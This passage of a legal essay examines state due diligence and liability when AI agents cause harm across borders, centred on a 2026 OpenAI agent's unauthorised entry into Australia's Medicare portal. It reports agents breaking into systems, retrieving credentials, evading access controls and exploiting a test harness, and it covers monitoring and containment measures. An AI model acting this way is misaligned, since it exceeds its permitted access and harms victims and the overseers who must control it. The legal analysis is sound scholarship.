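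**An agent that pays for its own servers.** An agent earns money online, uses it to rent servers under false names, and destroys hospital records in C. Investigators cannot trace the agent to a person or company, or even tell whose model it uses. Nobody knows which country A is, so C cannot hold it responsible. If investigators later recognised the model, its developer would be an identifiable operator, and C could ask how A had supervised it.

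B's position resembles Albania's in *Corfu Channel*, but C would struggle to prove that B knew about the agent if B had nothing like Albania's look-outs. C would need other evidence, such as earlier complaints about the same server or a report from the data centre to B's police. It could also ask B to explain what inquiries it had made, and a refusal would count against B. If B had received no warning and disconnected the agent soon after learning of it, B would not be responsible, and perhaps no state would be.

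A company in state A publishes a model for anyone to download. Thousands of people run copies in dozens of countries, and one copy, which a customer in state B has connected to the internet, damages a bank in state C. B is in the same position as any other host state. A could act effectively only before publication. To hold A responsible, C would have to show that A should have required an assessment before then, and that a competent assessment would have found this kind of danger.

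A might reply that the customer in B had removed the model's safeguards. Marques argues that well-documented forms of manipulation do not normally break the chain of causation, and that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented ones might. People often remove safeguards from published models, so A's excuse would be poor if this reasoning applies to permitting a model's publication as well as to deploying a system. Whether it does is uncertain. A could also point out that C's own government allowed the same download. That would not justify A's failure to assess the model, but it would make it harder for C to argue that every careful government would have stopped publication.

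**A host without technical capacity.** B is a small, poor country with one large, foreign-owned data centre. C reports that an agent there is attacking its hospitals, and nobody in B's government can examine the servers. B cannot reasonably be at fault for failing to detect the agent. But the Court held Albania responsible even though it had only a few small boats, because it had neglected a measure that needed no navy. B's police can likewise phone the data centre's manager, or go there with an order to disconnect the machines. If they do so promptly and the attack continues from another country, B has met its duty.

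C may lose patience and want to shut down the servers itself. Some governments claim a right to use force against non-State actors in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to deal with them. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, describes this doctrine as controversial. It also applies only after an armed attack, and few intrusions would amount to one. *Corfu Channel* also counts against C. Britain swept the strait in November 1946 without Albania's consent, partly to secure the mines as evidence, and the Court unanimously held that this violated Albanian sovereignty. The Court treated Albania's failures as extenuating circumstances but rejected Britain's claim of self-help. C would do better to offer B engineers and ask for its consent.

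## The 2026 breach of Australia's Medicare portal, tested against the duty

In June 2026 an AI agent run by the American company OpenAI entered a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare scheme without permission. As in the hypothetical case of the price-collecting agent, the developer was known, the task was lawful, and nobody at the company wanted the intrusion abroad. The damage was far smaller, and no international court is likely to hear the matter, but OpenAI and the Australian government have published enough about who knew what, and when, to apply the test to real facts.

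### What happened, and who knew

OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. Among other research questions, it asked the model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Just after failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the model turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which Services Australia runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on emails that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, puts the model's entry into the service between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in the United States.

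OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the statement. The agent found a non-public way into the service, ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI had not authorised any of this, and found no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records.

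OpenAI did not notice the breach for almost two months. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, it searched the records of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August. OpenAI waited another four weeks before telling Australia, in an email that arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September at an address Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw it the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it in New York on 23 September, during the UN General Assembly.

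The email reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but the 28 September statement lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. Either OpenAI learned more in between or the first notice was wrong. In both cases, Services Australia began its repairs with incomplete information.

OpenAI also named three other Australian sites. Its model obtained internal settings and logs through a public mapping tool of the New South Wales crime statistics bureau. Agents queried the reporting system of Victoria's health information agency, and OpenAI considers it unclear how much of the material involved should have been accessible. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

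### Australia's response

The government set up a taskforce and commissioned a rapid review. In its *Terms of Reference*, dated 24 September, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked for recommendations on reporting rules, coordination within government, the obligations of AI firms, the adequacy of existing laws and the security of government networks. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations. It did not release the findings behind them, according to *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents. The recommendation on reporting is to "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit, which is softer than some headlines implied. Ministers went further in announcing it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a planned regulator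 that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government rapidly or for refusing independent checks of their models. The legislation is due in parliament in 2027.

Albanese had promised "legal consequences", according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*. So far there have been none in court. The federal police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation. Government sources had already told the Australian broadcaster ABC that a breach of Australian law was unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*.

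A parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned the companies in October. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told it that the company's response had not been good enough, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). He said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during testing, which had allowed it to tell New South Wales about another improper access within 48 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that they could choose whether to notify a government, and said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

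Australia does not appear to have alleged that the United States broke international law. The review dealt with Australian arrangements and the conduct of companies, and Albanese took his complaint to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. After OpenAI apologised, Albanese called the company very constructive, according to Mediafax's *Compania OpenAI și-a cerut scuze public*. On 21 September, Australia joined more than 20 countries in calling for control of the most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) traces the call to the leaders of Finland and Norway. These responses give neither side much evidence in the dispute over whether due diligence binds states in cyberspace.

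The test that follows is therefore of a claim that Australia could have made but has not.

### The state of origin

The United States is the obvious state of origin because OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and American authorities can give orders to its managers. The Lowy Institute notes that there is no suggestion that Washington ordered the intrusion, so Australia could complain only that the United States failed to prevent it.

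OpenAI has not said where the computers running the agent were. If some were in another country, Australia could expect from that country only what states can expect from any country that merely hosts data centres. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents worked through other companies' browsing and download services, so an investigator who relied on network addresses might have blamed the wrong company or country. OpenAI's admission made such tracing unnecessary.

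The breach happened during internal training and evaluation. That would matter under the Council of Europe's convention, which excludes much research and testing, but customary due diligence has no such exception.

### Was the harm serious enough?

On the evidence so far, the duty probably did not cover the Medicare portal breach. The breach had no physical consequences, so it falls outside the International Law Commission's 2001 articles. Tallinn Rules 6 and 7 probably do not cover it either, because the Tallinn experts considered most spying lawful and Albanese called the direct implications of the breach "minor".

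Australia's better argument is that the agent ran commands and wrote files on a government server, as well as reading data. In 2019 the French armed forces ministry said that a state may breach French sovereignty merely by penetrating French systems without authorisation. On that view, Australia would not need to show that the portal stopped working. Many other governments look for some loss of function, or for interference with the business of government, and there is no report that the agent interrupted the service. Australia also has a practical reason not to argue for the French rule, because its own Signals Directorate operates on foreign networks.

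Counting all four sites together adds little, because one was not compromised and, at another, it is unclear whether the agents broke the site's rules.

The claim looks stronger if Australia relies on the risk rather than the result. The agent could perhaps have damaged the files it could write to, and the same model might have entered a hospital's system in search of the same statistics. As *Pulp Mills* shows, a state can breach a duty to assess a dangerous activity even if no one has yet been harmed. But Australia would then have to prove that the United States should have seen the danger by 18 June.

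### What the United States knew by 18 June

No American official can have known about the agent's entry when it happened, since OpenAI did not. This rules out a claim like Britain's in *Corfu Channel*, where Albania's look-outs could see the strait. The remaining question is whether American officials should have known that such agents might do this.

Most of the evidence that now makes the danger look obvious became public later. EJIL: Talk! mentions four of the episodes below. Some of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident (August 2026) and from Anadolu Agency's account of Anthropic's disclosure (July 2026).

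| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over a German website | Spring | 4 September |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations during evaluations | From April | 30 July |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July |

Two of these began before the Medicare breach, but there is no public sign that American officials had heard of either by then.

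There were earlier warnings. In September 2024 OpenAI published a safety report on its o1 model, which described a test in which the target was not working and the model completed the task by exploiting a fault in OpenAI's own testing set-up. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. An attentive official could have put together the first report, which showed a model getting around an obstacle without being told to, and the second, which showed that a model could break into real companies. But neither showed a model outside the laboratory breaking into an organisation on its own initiative to get around an obstacle while it looked up statistics.

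The danger was foreseeable in June, but less clearly than it is now. A court would probably accept that a government with as much expertise as the United States should have asked its developers what their agents could reach during training, but it would be much more reluctant to accept that officials should have expected this intrusion.

### The rules in force

US federal law barely addressed the problem. The main computer crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access computers without authorisation, and can cover computers abroad. It deters hackers but is poorly suited to cases where the company did not know what its agent was doing. Congress had passed no law requiring developers to test models, confine them or report incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers of the largest models to give the government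 information about their training and safety tests, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The Commerce Department's testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, but these centred on models headed for release, and the model involved in the breach was not.

California did more with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of that internal use. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious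 injury. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

These measures count in the United States' favour, because international law treats a state of a federation as part of the country. But SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), certain thefts of a model, and a model deceiving its own developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent breaking into a foreign government's server and copying statistics fits none of these.

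Even if it had, the deadline would have been about 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia, and the report would have gone to Sacramento. The act lets the office pass reports to the federal government but does not require anyone to tell a foreign government, which is a large gap for a duty meant to protect other states.

In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not suspend SB 53, but if the United States relies on California's diligence, it will find it awkward to explain why it wanted the courts to strike down similar laws.

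### Was there a duty to warn?

A warning in August would have been useful. The intrusion had ended, but the weakness was still there for anyone else to find, and Services Australia began repairs within days of reading the email.

Under *Corfu Channel*, though, the duty to warn rests on the state that knows, and OpenAI's knowledge does not count as the United States' knowledge. Whether OpenAI told any American official before 10 September is not public, and is probably the most important missing fact in the case. Suppose a federal agency knew in August that an American company's agent had taken credentials to an Australian government system, and said nothing when it could have warned Australia with an email. A breach of the duty to warn would then be fairly easy to argue, provided the danger was serious enough to create that duty.

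If no official knew, Australia would have to argue that the United States should have required companies to report to its government or directly to the victim. That is a reasonable demand of a state with most of the world's frontier laboratories. But Australia had no such rule itself, so it would struggle to show that every careful government had one by the summer of 2026.

No one at Services Australia saw the email for almost 36 hours. That delay bears on how much difference an earlier notice would have made, but it does not excuse four weeks of silence.

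### The case for a breach, and the case against

Australia's best claim would accuse the United States of letting companies train agents on the live internet with no rules about what those agents could touch, no inspections, and no duty to tell anyone when something went wrong. The Medicare statistics would be a minor part of it. The United States had more capacity to act than any other government, but it had dropped its only federal reporting requirement. Within weeks of admitting the breach, OpenAI had blocked live internet access in these research environments, supplied stored copies of web pages instead, and set up monitoring that it says would have caught the agent and alerted staff. A regulator could have asked for all of these precautions in 2025. Under the standard in *Pulp Mills* and the climate opinion, a government that had neither made rules for its developers nor looked into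 the risk could not show a good-faith effort.

The United States could reply that it had done something, since it had a criminal law, a testing body and the leading state's statute, which was among the first of its kind anywhere. The EU's AI Act already required developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, but those duties mainly concern models on the EU market, and this model was never on any market. The harm was minor by the victim's own account. The United States could also cite its doubts about a general duty in cyberspace, and Australia is poorly placed to enforce such a duty because it has never clearly accepted one itself.

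On these facts Australia would probably lose, mainly because the harm was not serious enough and perhaps also because the duty is not binding. That would not mean the United States took reasonable care. If the agent had instead wiped the records that Medicare uses to pay for treatment, the harm would be plain and the argument would be about American rules, where the defence is much weaker. The difference between those two outcomes was mostly due to luck, or at least not to anything a government did.

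Rajesh Veeraraghavan, a Georgetown University academic whom Hall quotes, thinks the AI companies alone should be responsible. That is reasonable as a view about who should pay, but it would leave the public authorities with no reason of their own to make the companies careful.

### Hugging Face and the German website

Australia learned of the Medicare intrusion and who was behind it from the same email. By contrast, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and other tools for developers, disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken in a few days earlier, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had likely done it. Between those dates, the attack looked from outside like any other unsolved intrusion, and nobody could say which government ought to have prevented it.

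Hugging Face is an American company, so as far as anyone has shown, the attack raised few questions between states. If the target had been a hospital group in Sydney, Australia would have faced agents with no identifiable operator until 20 July, and could have turned only to the governments of countries whose servers it could see in the attack. On 20 July the incident would have become an unintended act by a known company, and Australia could have pursued its full claim against the United States, although the agents' conduct had not changed.

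OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, which suggests that during such a gap a host government could order every large developer in the country to search for the attack and report back. Such searches are feasible. OpenAI's covered billions of runs, and Infobae reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that his company had checked hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar case on Australian sites. The order would not find an agent running on a downloaded model, or one whose developer kept no logs. But if a foreign hospital were under attack and Washington declined even to ask its few frontier companies to search, the refusal would be good evidence of a lack of care, whoever turned out to be responsible for the attack.

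In the spring, a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a website in Germany and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. According to EJIL: Talk!, Reuters reported the incident on 4 September. Germany would be a better claimant than Australia in one respect, because it already regards due diligence in cyberspace as a binding obligation. It would still have to show serious harm, and one hijacked website is a minor harm unless the owner depended on it. Germany might also have had a duty of its own. Once German authorities knew that agents were coordinating through the site, other states could have asked Germany to have it taken offline if those agents were attacking other countries.

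The timing makes the lack of a reporting rule look worse. If someone at OpenAI had noticed the takeover in the spring, and the law had required the company to tell a regulator, officials would have had a concrete warning before 18 June. But nothing public shows that OpenAI noticed at the time, and a company can't report what it hasn't detected, so rules about monitoring have to come first.

### After the disclosures

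Since late September the United States has had OpenAI's own published account of an unauthorised entry into a foreign government's system, in addition to the reports about Hugging Face and Anthropic. If an American developer's agent enters another country's health system in 2027, whether the United States met its duty will depend on what it did in the meantime. Promises from companies would help its case somewhat, but rules that officials check would help a good deal more, because the duty belongs to the state.

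The disclosures also changed what counts as reasonable. Training an agent on stored copies of web pages used to be one option among several, but the most prominent developer has now adopted it, and a regulator that lets another company do without it should have a reason. The Lowy Institute reports that in August Anthropic caught agents attacking outside systems, and that the attacks had gone on for hours after the company's own logs showed that the target was out of bounds. A rule that requires developers to keep logs would not have been enough, because a person or an automated system also has to stop the agent when the logs show a problem.

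A duty to stop a particular intrusion will still usually depend on a precise warning from the victim, and the Medicare emails show how easily a warning can fail to reach the right person. A foreign ministry that wants to hold another state responsible would be wise to send its own notice to a named official and keep proof that it was received.

All of this applies to every government that hosts developers, perhaps soon including Australia's. Information Age reports that Canberra is trying to persuade AI companies to train their models there, partly because it expects to gain more access to the companies and more influence over them. If it succeeds, Australia will be a state of origin too. It could not then claim not to know what such agents do, and its neighbours could quote its own ministers on how quickly a government should hear about a breach.

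## What follows when a state has failed, and when none has

Under the Commission's Articles on state responsibility, a state that has broken an international obligation must stop the breach (Article 30) and repair the injury. If an AI agent in a local data centre is attacking a foreign hospital while the host government does nothing, the government must take the steps that due diligence required, such as ordering the data centre to disconnect the machines. It may also have to give an assurance that the failure will not recur. In *LaGrand* (2001), American officials had not told two German brothers facing the death penalty of their right to consular help. The International Court of Justice held that an American programme to train officials met Germany's request for a general assurance. A government that had left AI developers unsupervised could give a similar assurance by passing a licensing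 law and paying for inspectors.

Reparation must be full (Article 31) and takes three forms. Restitution restores the earlier situation, for example by recovering wiped records or deleting copied ones. Compensation covers losses that can be valued in money, including lost profits. Satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach or a formal apology, covers injuries that the other two cannot repair. OpenAI's apology over the Medicare portal breach was not satisfaction in this sense, because it came from a company and no state had admitted a breach.

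If the responsible state does neither, the injured state may take countermeasures (Articles 49 to 54), such as suspending a treaty that gives the other state's airlines landing rights. It must first call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, except for urgent steps to preserve its rights. It may not use force, its response must be proportionate to the injury, and it must stop once the other state complies. It also acts at its own risk, because if a court later decides that due diligence does not bind states in cyberspace, or that the harm was too slight, the injured state will be the only one that broke the law.

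A government whose hospitals are under attack may prefer to act directly and shut down the foreign server. Countermeasures are poorly suited to this because they exist to press another government into acting, and they are not available against a government that did nothing wrong. The plea of necessity (Article 25) can apply even if no state has breached an obligation. It excuses an act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, provided that the act does not seriously impair an essential interest of the other state. Shutting down a server to save a hospital network might qualify if the host government could not act in time, but the theft of a customer list would not justify it. The acting state may still owe compensation, for instance to the data centre's other customers (Article 27).

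### When the breach occurs

In 1978 Roberto Ago proposed that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if it fails to take preventive action and the event then occurs. Some members of the International Law Commission (1978) feared that this would make such duties absolute. Ago replied that the event alone would not be a breach. The rule remains in Article 14(3) of the 2001 Articles, under which the breach occurs when the event occurs and lasts as long as the event does.

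Suppose that in January a government starts letting developers train agents on the live internet without any rules, and in June an agent wipes a foreign hospital's records. Under Article 14(3), the government breaches its duty to prevent in June. Before then, the hospital's government could complain, but it could not demand cessation or take countermeasures on this ground, however reckless the policy.

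Procedural duties are easier to enforce early because, as in *Pulp Mills*, a breach does not depend on harm. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess effects abroad before building a road beside the San Juan River, although Nicaragua had not proved significant harm to the river. The court declared the breach but awarded Nicaragua no money. A government worried about a foreign AI laboratory could hope for a similar judgment before any accident, which would be useful in a later claim for damage.

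### Proving that care would have prevented the harm

*Bosnia v. Serbia* shows how hard it can be to win compensation for a state's failure to prevent harm. The Court found that Serbia should have tried to prevent the Srebrenica genocide, then asked whether there was a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between that failure and the killings (paragraph 462). It could not conclude with sufficient certainty that the genocide would not have happened if Serbia had done its duty. Crimes of War (2007) observed that Serbia would have been liable for compensation, presumably on a massive scale, if the Court had found that it committed genocide itself. For the failure to prevent genocide, Bosnia received only a declaration, although the Court also told Serbia to hand over people accused of genocide.

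Serbia could not avoid a finding of breach by arguing that its efforts would have failed, but it did not have to pay compensation because it was uncertain whether they would have worked. An article summarised in the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Reparations Database* calls this reasoning contradictory and criticises the Court for not finding a way to compensate the victims' heirs, though it concedes that Bosnia had not explicitly asked for money. "Contradictory" is probably too strong, since whether a state tried and whether trying would have worked are different questions. But the result favours a state that never tries, because nobody can then know what its efforts would have achieved.

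With AI agents, a court could sometimes estimate the chance that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm. In the invented example of a hospital network, testing cut the yearly chance of a shutdown from 2% to 0.5%. If the government required no testing and a shutdown followed, the chance that testing would have prevented it is (2 − 0.5) ÷ 2, or 75%. A court that asked whether prevention was more likely than not would award the whole $400 million loss. A court that compensated the hospital's state for the lost chance would award $300 million, and one that demanded near certainty would award nothing. The 2007 test sounds closest to near certainty, but the Court repeated it in its 2025 climate opinion and called it flexible enough for climate change, where causes are far more diffuse.

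Causation is much easier to prove when a government ignored a precise warning. In *Corfu Channel*, the British ships would presumably have stayed out of the minefield if Albania had warned them. The Court awarded Britain £843,947 in December 1949 and did not reduce the amount to account for the responsibility of whoever laid the mines. The Commission cites the case in its commentary to Article 31 and concludes that practice does not support reducing reparation when someone else also contributed to the injury. If a host government receives a server's address on Monday and leaves the agent running until Wednesday, the victim's state can fairly claim for the damage done once the government had time to act. Collecting the money can be harder, as Albania did not settle until 1992, for $2 million.

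### When the burden of proof shifted

The injured state did better in the International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2022), the reparations judgment in *DRC v. Uganda*. Ugandan troops had occupied Ituri, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2005 the Court held that Uganda, as the occupying power, had failed in its duty of vigilance to prevent abuses there, including those by armed groups acting on their own account. In 2022 it held that Uganda had to pay for a particular injury in Ituri unless it could show that the injury did not result from that failure (paragraph 78). Uganda did not bear this burden of proof for injuries outside Ituri.

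The Court also accepted that the war had made detailed proof hard to obtain. Instead of valuing each loss, it awarded global sums of $225 million for harm to people, $40 million for damage to property and $60 million for the plunder of natural resources. Ventura records in *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* that Uganda had to pay the total of $325 million in five yearly instalments of $65 million, the last due on 1 September 2026. Congo had claimed more than $11 billion. Global sums could help a country where an AI agent had damaged thousands of small businesses and few of them could document their losses.

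The shift in the burden of proof will be harder to carry over. A state injured by an AI agent could argue that the host government, like an occupier, controls the territory and has access to the evidence, such as server logs and the developer's test results. But the Court based the shift on the special duties of an occupying army, and *Corfu Channel* left the burden on the victim. *Corfu Channel* also gives victims latitude to rely on circumstantial evidence, which may be more useful. If the host government let the logs disappear after a foreign complaint, a court could infer that they would have supported the victim.

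### When every state was careful

Even with testing, the hospital in the invented example faces a 0.5% chance of a shutdown each year. If one happens, the careful state of origin has broken no rule, and the hospital bears the $400 million loss. Liability without breach is a duty to compensate for harm even when nobody has broken a rule.

In a 1996 draft, the International Law Commission started from the principle that the victim "should not be left to bear the entire loss", and it contemplated compensation for harm from lawful activities. Its final text, *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), assumes that the state of origin has met its due diligence duties and deals with damage that occurs anyway. The Commission gave two examples of how this can happen: precautions may prove inadequate, or the risk may have been impossible to identify when the state authorised the activity.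 Both could easily happen with an AI agent.

Under Principle 4, each state should ensure prompt and adequate compensation for victims of hazardous activities on its territory or under its control. It should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require insurance or another financial guarantee. Where appropriate, it should also set up industry funds, and if these measures are not enough, it should ensure that additional money is available. The Commission found that states had themselves accepted liability essentially only for activities in outer space, so it placed the main burden on the operator and did not specify the state's share.

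The principles fit AI agents imperfectly. They define the operator as whoever commands or controls the activity when the incident occurs, which describes the owner of a chemical plant better than the developer of an agent it no longer controls. The Commission allowed a treaty or statute to name someone else, so a legislature could solve this by naming the developer. A bigger difficulty is that the principles, like the 2001 articles on prevention, cover only physical consequences, which would probably exclude a purely digital loss. They are also not binding, because in *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006), the UN General Assembly commended them to governments without turning them into a treaty.

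### Satellites and Cosmos 954

Under Article II of the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to an aircraft in flight. A state counts as a launching state if it launches the object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility. Several states can therefore be liable for one satellite, and the victim can claim the whole sum from any of them. The Convention requires fault for damage in space, presumably because everyone there has chosen to take part in a risky activity.

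On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada and the United States searched a huge area of snow and ice. The operation cost Canada almost C$14 million, of which it claimed a little over C$6 million from the Soviet Union. In April 1981 the two governments settled for C$3 million, and the Soviet Union did not admit liability.

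The settlement is the only well-known use of the Convention, and it is a mixed precedent. Canada did not have to show that Soviet engineers had been careless, which would have been almost impossible in 1978. But it had to bargain, because a claims commission's decision under the Convention is binding only if both states agree. The Convention also defines damage as injury to people and loss of or damage to property, so it was arguable whether the cost of searching for debris counted. An equivalent treaty for AI agents would need to specify whether the cost of inspecting and rebuilding computer systems counts, since that may be most of the cost of an intrusion.

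Governments accepted absolute liability for satellites when few countries launched them and governments did nearly all the launching. With AI, private companies take most of the risks and earn most of the profits. A treaty that made each state pay for any harm caused by the agents it hosts would also place the heaviest burden on countries that only rent out computers.

### Nuclear accidents

Nuclear treaties make the operator of the installation liable without proof of fault and direct all claims to that operator, an arrangement called channelling. A victim doesn't have to work out whether the builder, a parts supplier or the operator's own staff caused the accident. In return, the law can cap the operator's liability and set a time limit for claims.

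Compensation for nuclear accidents comes in layers. Under the Paris Convention, according to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), at least €700 million comes from the operator's insurance, €500 million from the state where the installation stands and €300 million from the member states together. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required private insurance, with a cap that Tran puts at $50–65 million, and had the federal government cover losses beyond it. Congress later replaced most of the federal layer with a pool to which the owners of all reactors contribute if damage from an accident at one reactor exceeds the insurance.

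The nuclear liability treaties bind only the states that join them. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to farmers abroad whose produce was contaminated. No government brought a formal claim against it, though several had reason to. An AI treaty would fail in the same way if the countries with the most capable developers stayed out.

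### Who pays when nobody can find the operator

A nuclear reactor is easy to find and has a licensed operator. An AI agent can be hidden and have no identifiable operator, in which case strict operator liability gives the victim nobody to sue. The original Vienna Convention of 1963 addressed part of this problem for nuclear material. If material was stolen, lost or abandoned, the operator who had been responsible for it could remain liable for up to 20 years after the loss. A similar rule for AI would keep a developer liable for a stolen model, or for an agent that copied itself to another company's servers, though investigators would still have to identify the model.

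The space treaty does not require anyone to identify a human operator, only a launching state. If the AI equivalent were the country hosting the server, victims would often know which state to ask for compensation. That country's taxpayers would then pay, even if their government had no way of noticing the agent.

The compensation system for oil spills is a better model. An international fund, financed by companies that receive oil shipped by sea, compensates victims of tanker spills when the shipowner cannot pay enough or is not liable. It can also pay when nobody can identify the ship, if the oil came from a tanker. After tar washed up along Israel's Mediterranean coast in February 2021, the fund's governing body accepted that an unknown tanker was the likely source and agreed to pay compensation. Britain's motor insurers similarly share the cost of compensating victims of untraced drivers.

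| Regime | Who pays | If nobody can find the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | The careless state | Works if the host knew, or should have known, and could have acted |
| 2006 principles | The operator, then funds and perhaps the state | Depends on the funds, which no state is bound to create |
| Space Liability Convention | Any launching state | Works if victims can identify the state |
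| Nuclear conventions | The operator, then one or more states | Works only if investigators can trace the material to a licensed operator |
| Oil pollution fund | Oil receivers | Works if the oil came from a tanker |

### Strict liability for AI companies

No treaty of this kind covers AI, so current proposals are mostly about domestic law. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for the acts of AI agents, especially for model developers. *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (Khaleej Times, 2026), an AFP report on the Hugging Face attack, describes the main choice in American law as one between strict liability and negligence, under which the victim must show that the company fell short of a standard of care. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, notes that this standard is largely unwritten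 for an agent that escapes its test environment. Gabriel Weil, also a law professor, points out that OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an agent very differently. Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not sue for the time being, so no court has had the chance to rule on the attack.

The case for strict liability is strong where the operator is known. Under a negligence rule, the victim bears the loss from any accident that reasonable care would not have prevented, while the company keeps the profits from running the agent. A foreign hospital would also have to prove what went wrong inside a system that the developer may not understand. In the hypothetical hospital example, a strictly liable company would face an expected loss of about $2 million a year after testing, which an insurer could probably cover.

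Tran reports two main objections to strict liability. It may be unfair when nobody could have foreseen or prevented the harm, and it may slow an industry that governments consider strategic. The unfairness seems modest if the company chose to connect the agent to other people's systems and can insure against the harm. The second objection is stronger for small firms. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model may be unable to inspect the model or pay for a disaster. Channelling all liability to the developer would protect the start-up, but it would also protect a customer who had deliberately removed the safeguards. Germany and Austria raised a similar complaint about the Paris Convention, which shields negligent suppliers. A sensible compromise would let the victim claim from the developer and the developer recover from a customer who had misused the model.

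Strict liability is also much weaker against catastrophe, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. In the earlier invented figures, confining the agent cost $20 million a year. It avoided $2 million in expected hospital losses and another $25 million by halving a one-in-10,000 chance of a $500 billion disaster. A company with $50 billion in assets could lose at most a tenth of the $500 billion, so halving the chance of disaster would save it only $2.5 million. With a total saving of $4.5 million, it would not confine the agent, even though doing so would avoid $27 million in expected losses overall.

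Weil proposed in 2024 that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases when a company's conduct also risked a disaster too large to insure. This would give the company a reason to care about the larger danger while it could still pay, but judges would have to estimate the probability of events that have never happened. Licensing and inspection seem more reliable for such risks.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers some of these harms. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, property damage and the destruction of personal data without proving fault. But a hospital or ministry cannot claim for its own losses, and the directive does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, as in the Medicare portal breach, because that model was never placed on the market. The European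 Commission has withdrawn its separate proposal for an AI liability directive.

### Compensation funds for AI

A fund could pay victims when the operator is unknown or bankrupt. Tran compares several models but deliberately does not propose a particular institution. One model is the no-fault scheme that compensated people in poorer countries for injuries from COVID-19 vaccines, without requiring them to prove a manufacturer's fault in a foreign court. Tran doubts that the reason for public support of that scheme applies to AI, because vaccination protects the public whereas private companies develop AI mainly for profit. A fund that used taxes could leave the public with the losses while the companies kept the gains.

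Charging developers instead, according to their revenue or their use of computing power, would answer that complaint but create others. Careful companies would subsidise careless ones. A company might also gain from being hard to trace, since the pool would pay for damage that nobody could link to the company. The fund would therefore need a right to recover money from operators identified later, and membership should require companies to keep logs that let others recognise their agents.

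Eligibility is a harder problem. Tar on a beach usually shows that a ship was to blame, but an intrusion by an AI agent may look exactly like one by a skilled criminal. Requiring proof that an agent had acted alone would exclude many of the victims the fund was meant to help, while paying for every unsolved intrusion would make AI companies cover ordinary cybercrime as well. The fund could reasonably pay when the evidence showed that an AI agent was probably the cause, whether or not a person had directed it, and only for serious harm, such as injury or the prolonged loss of an essential service.

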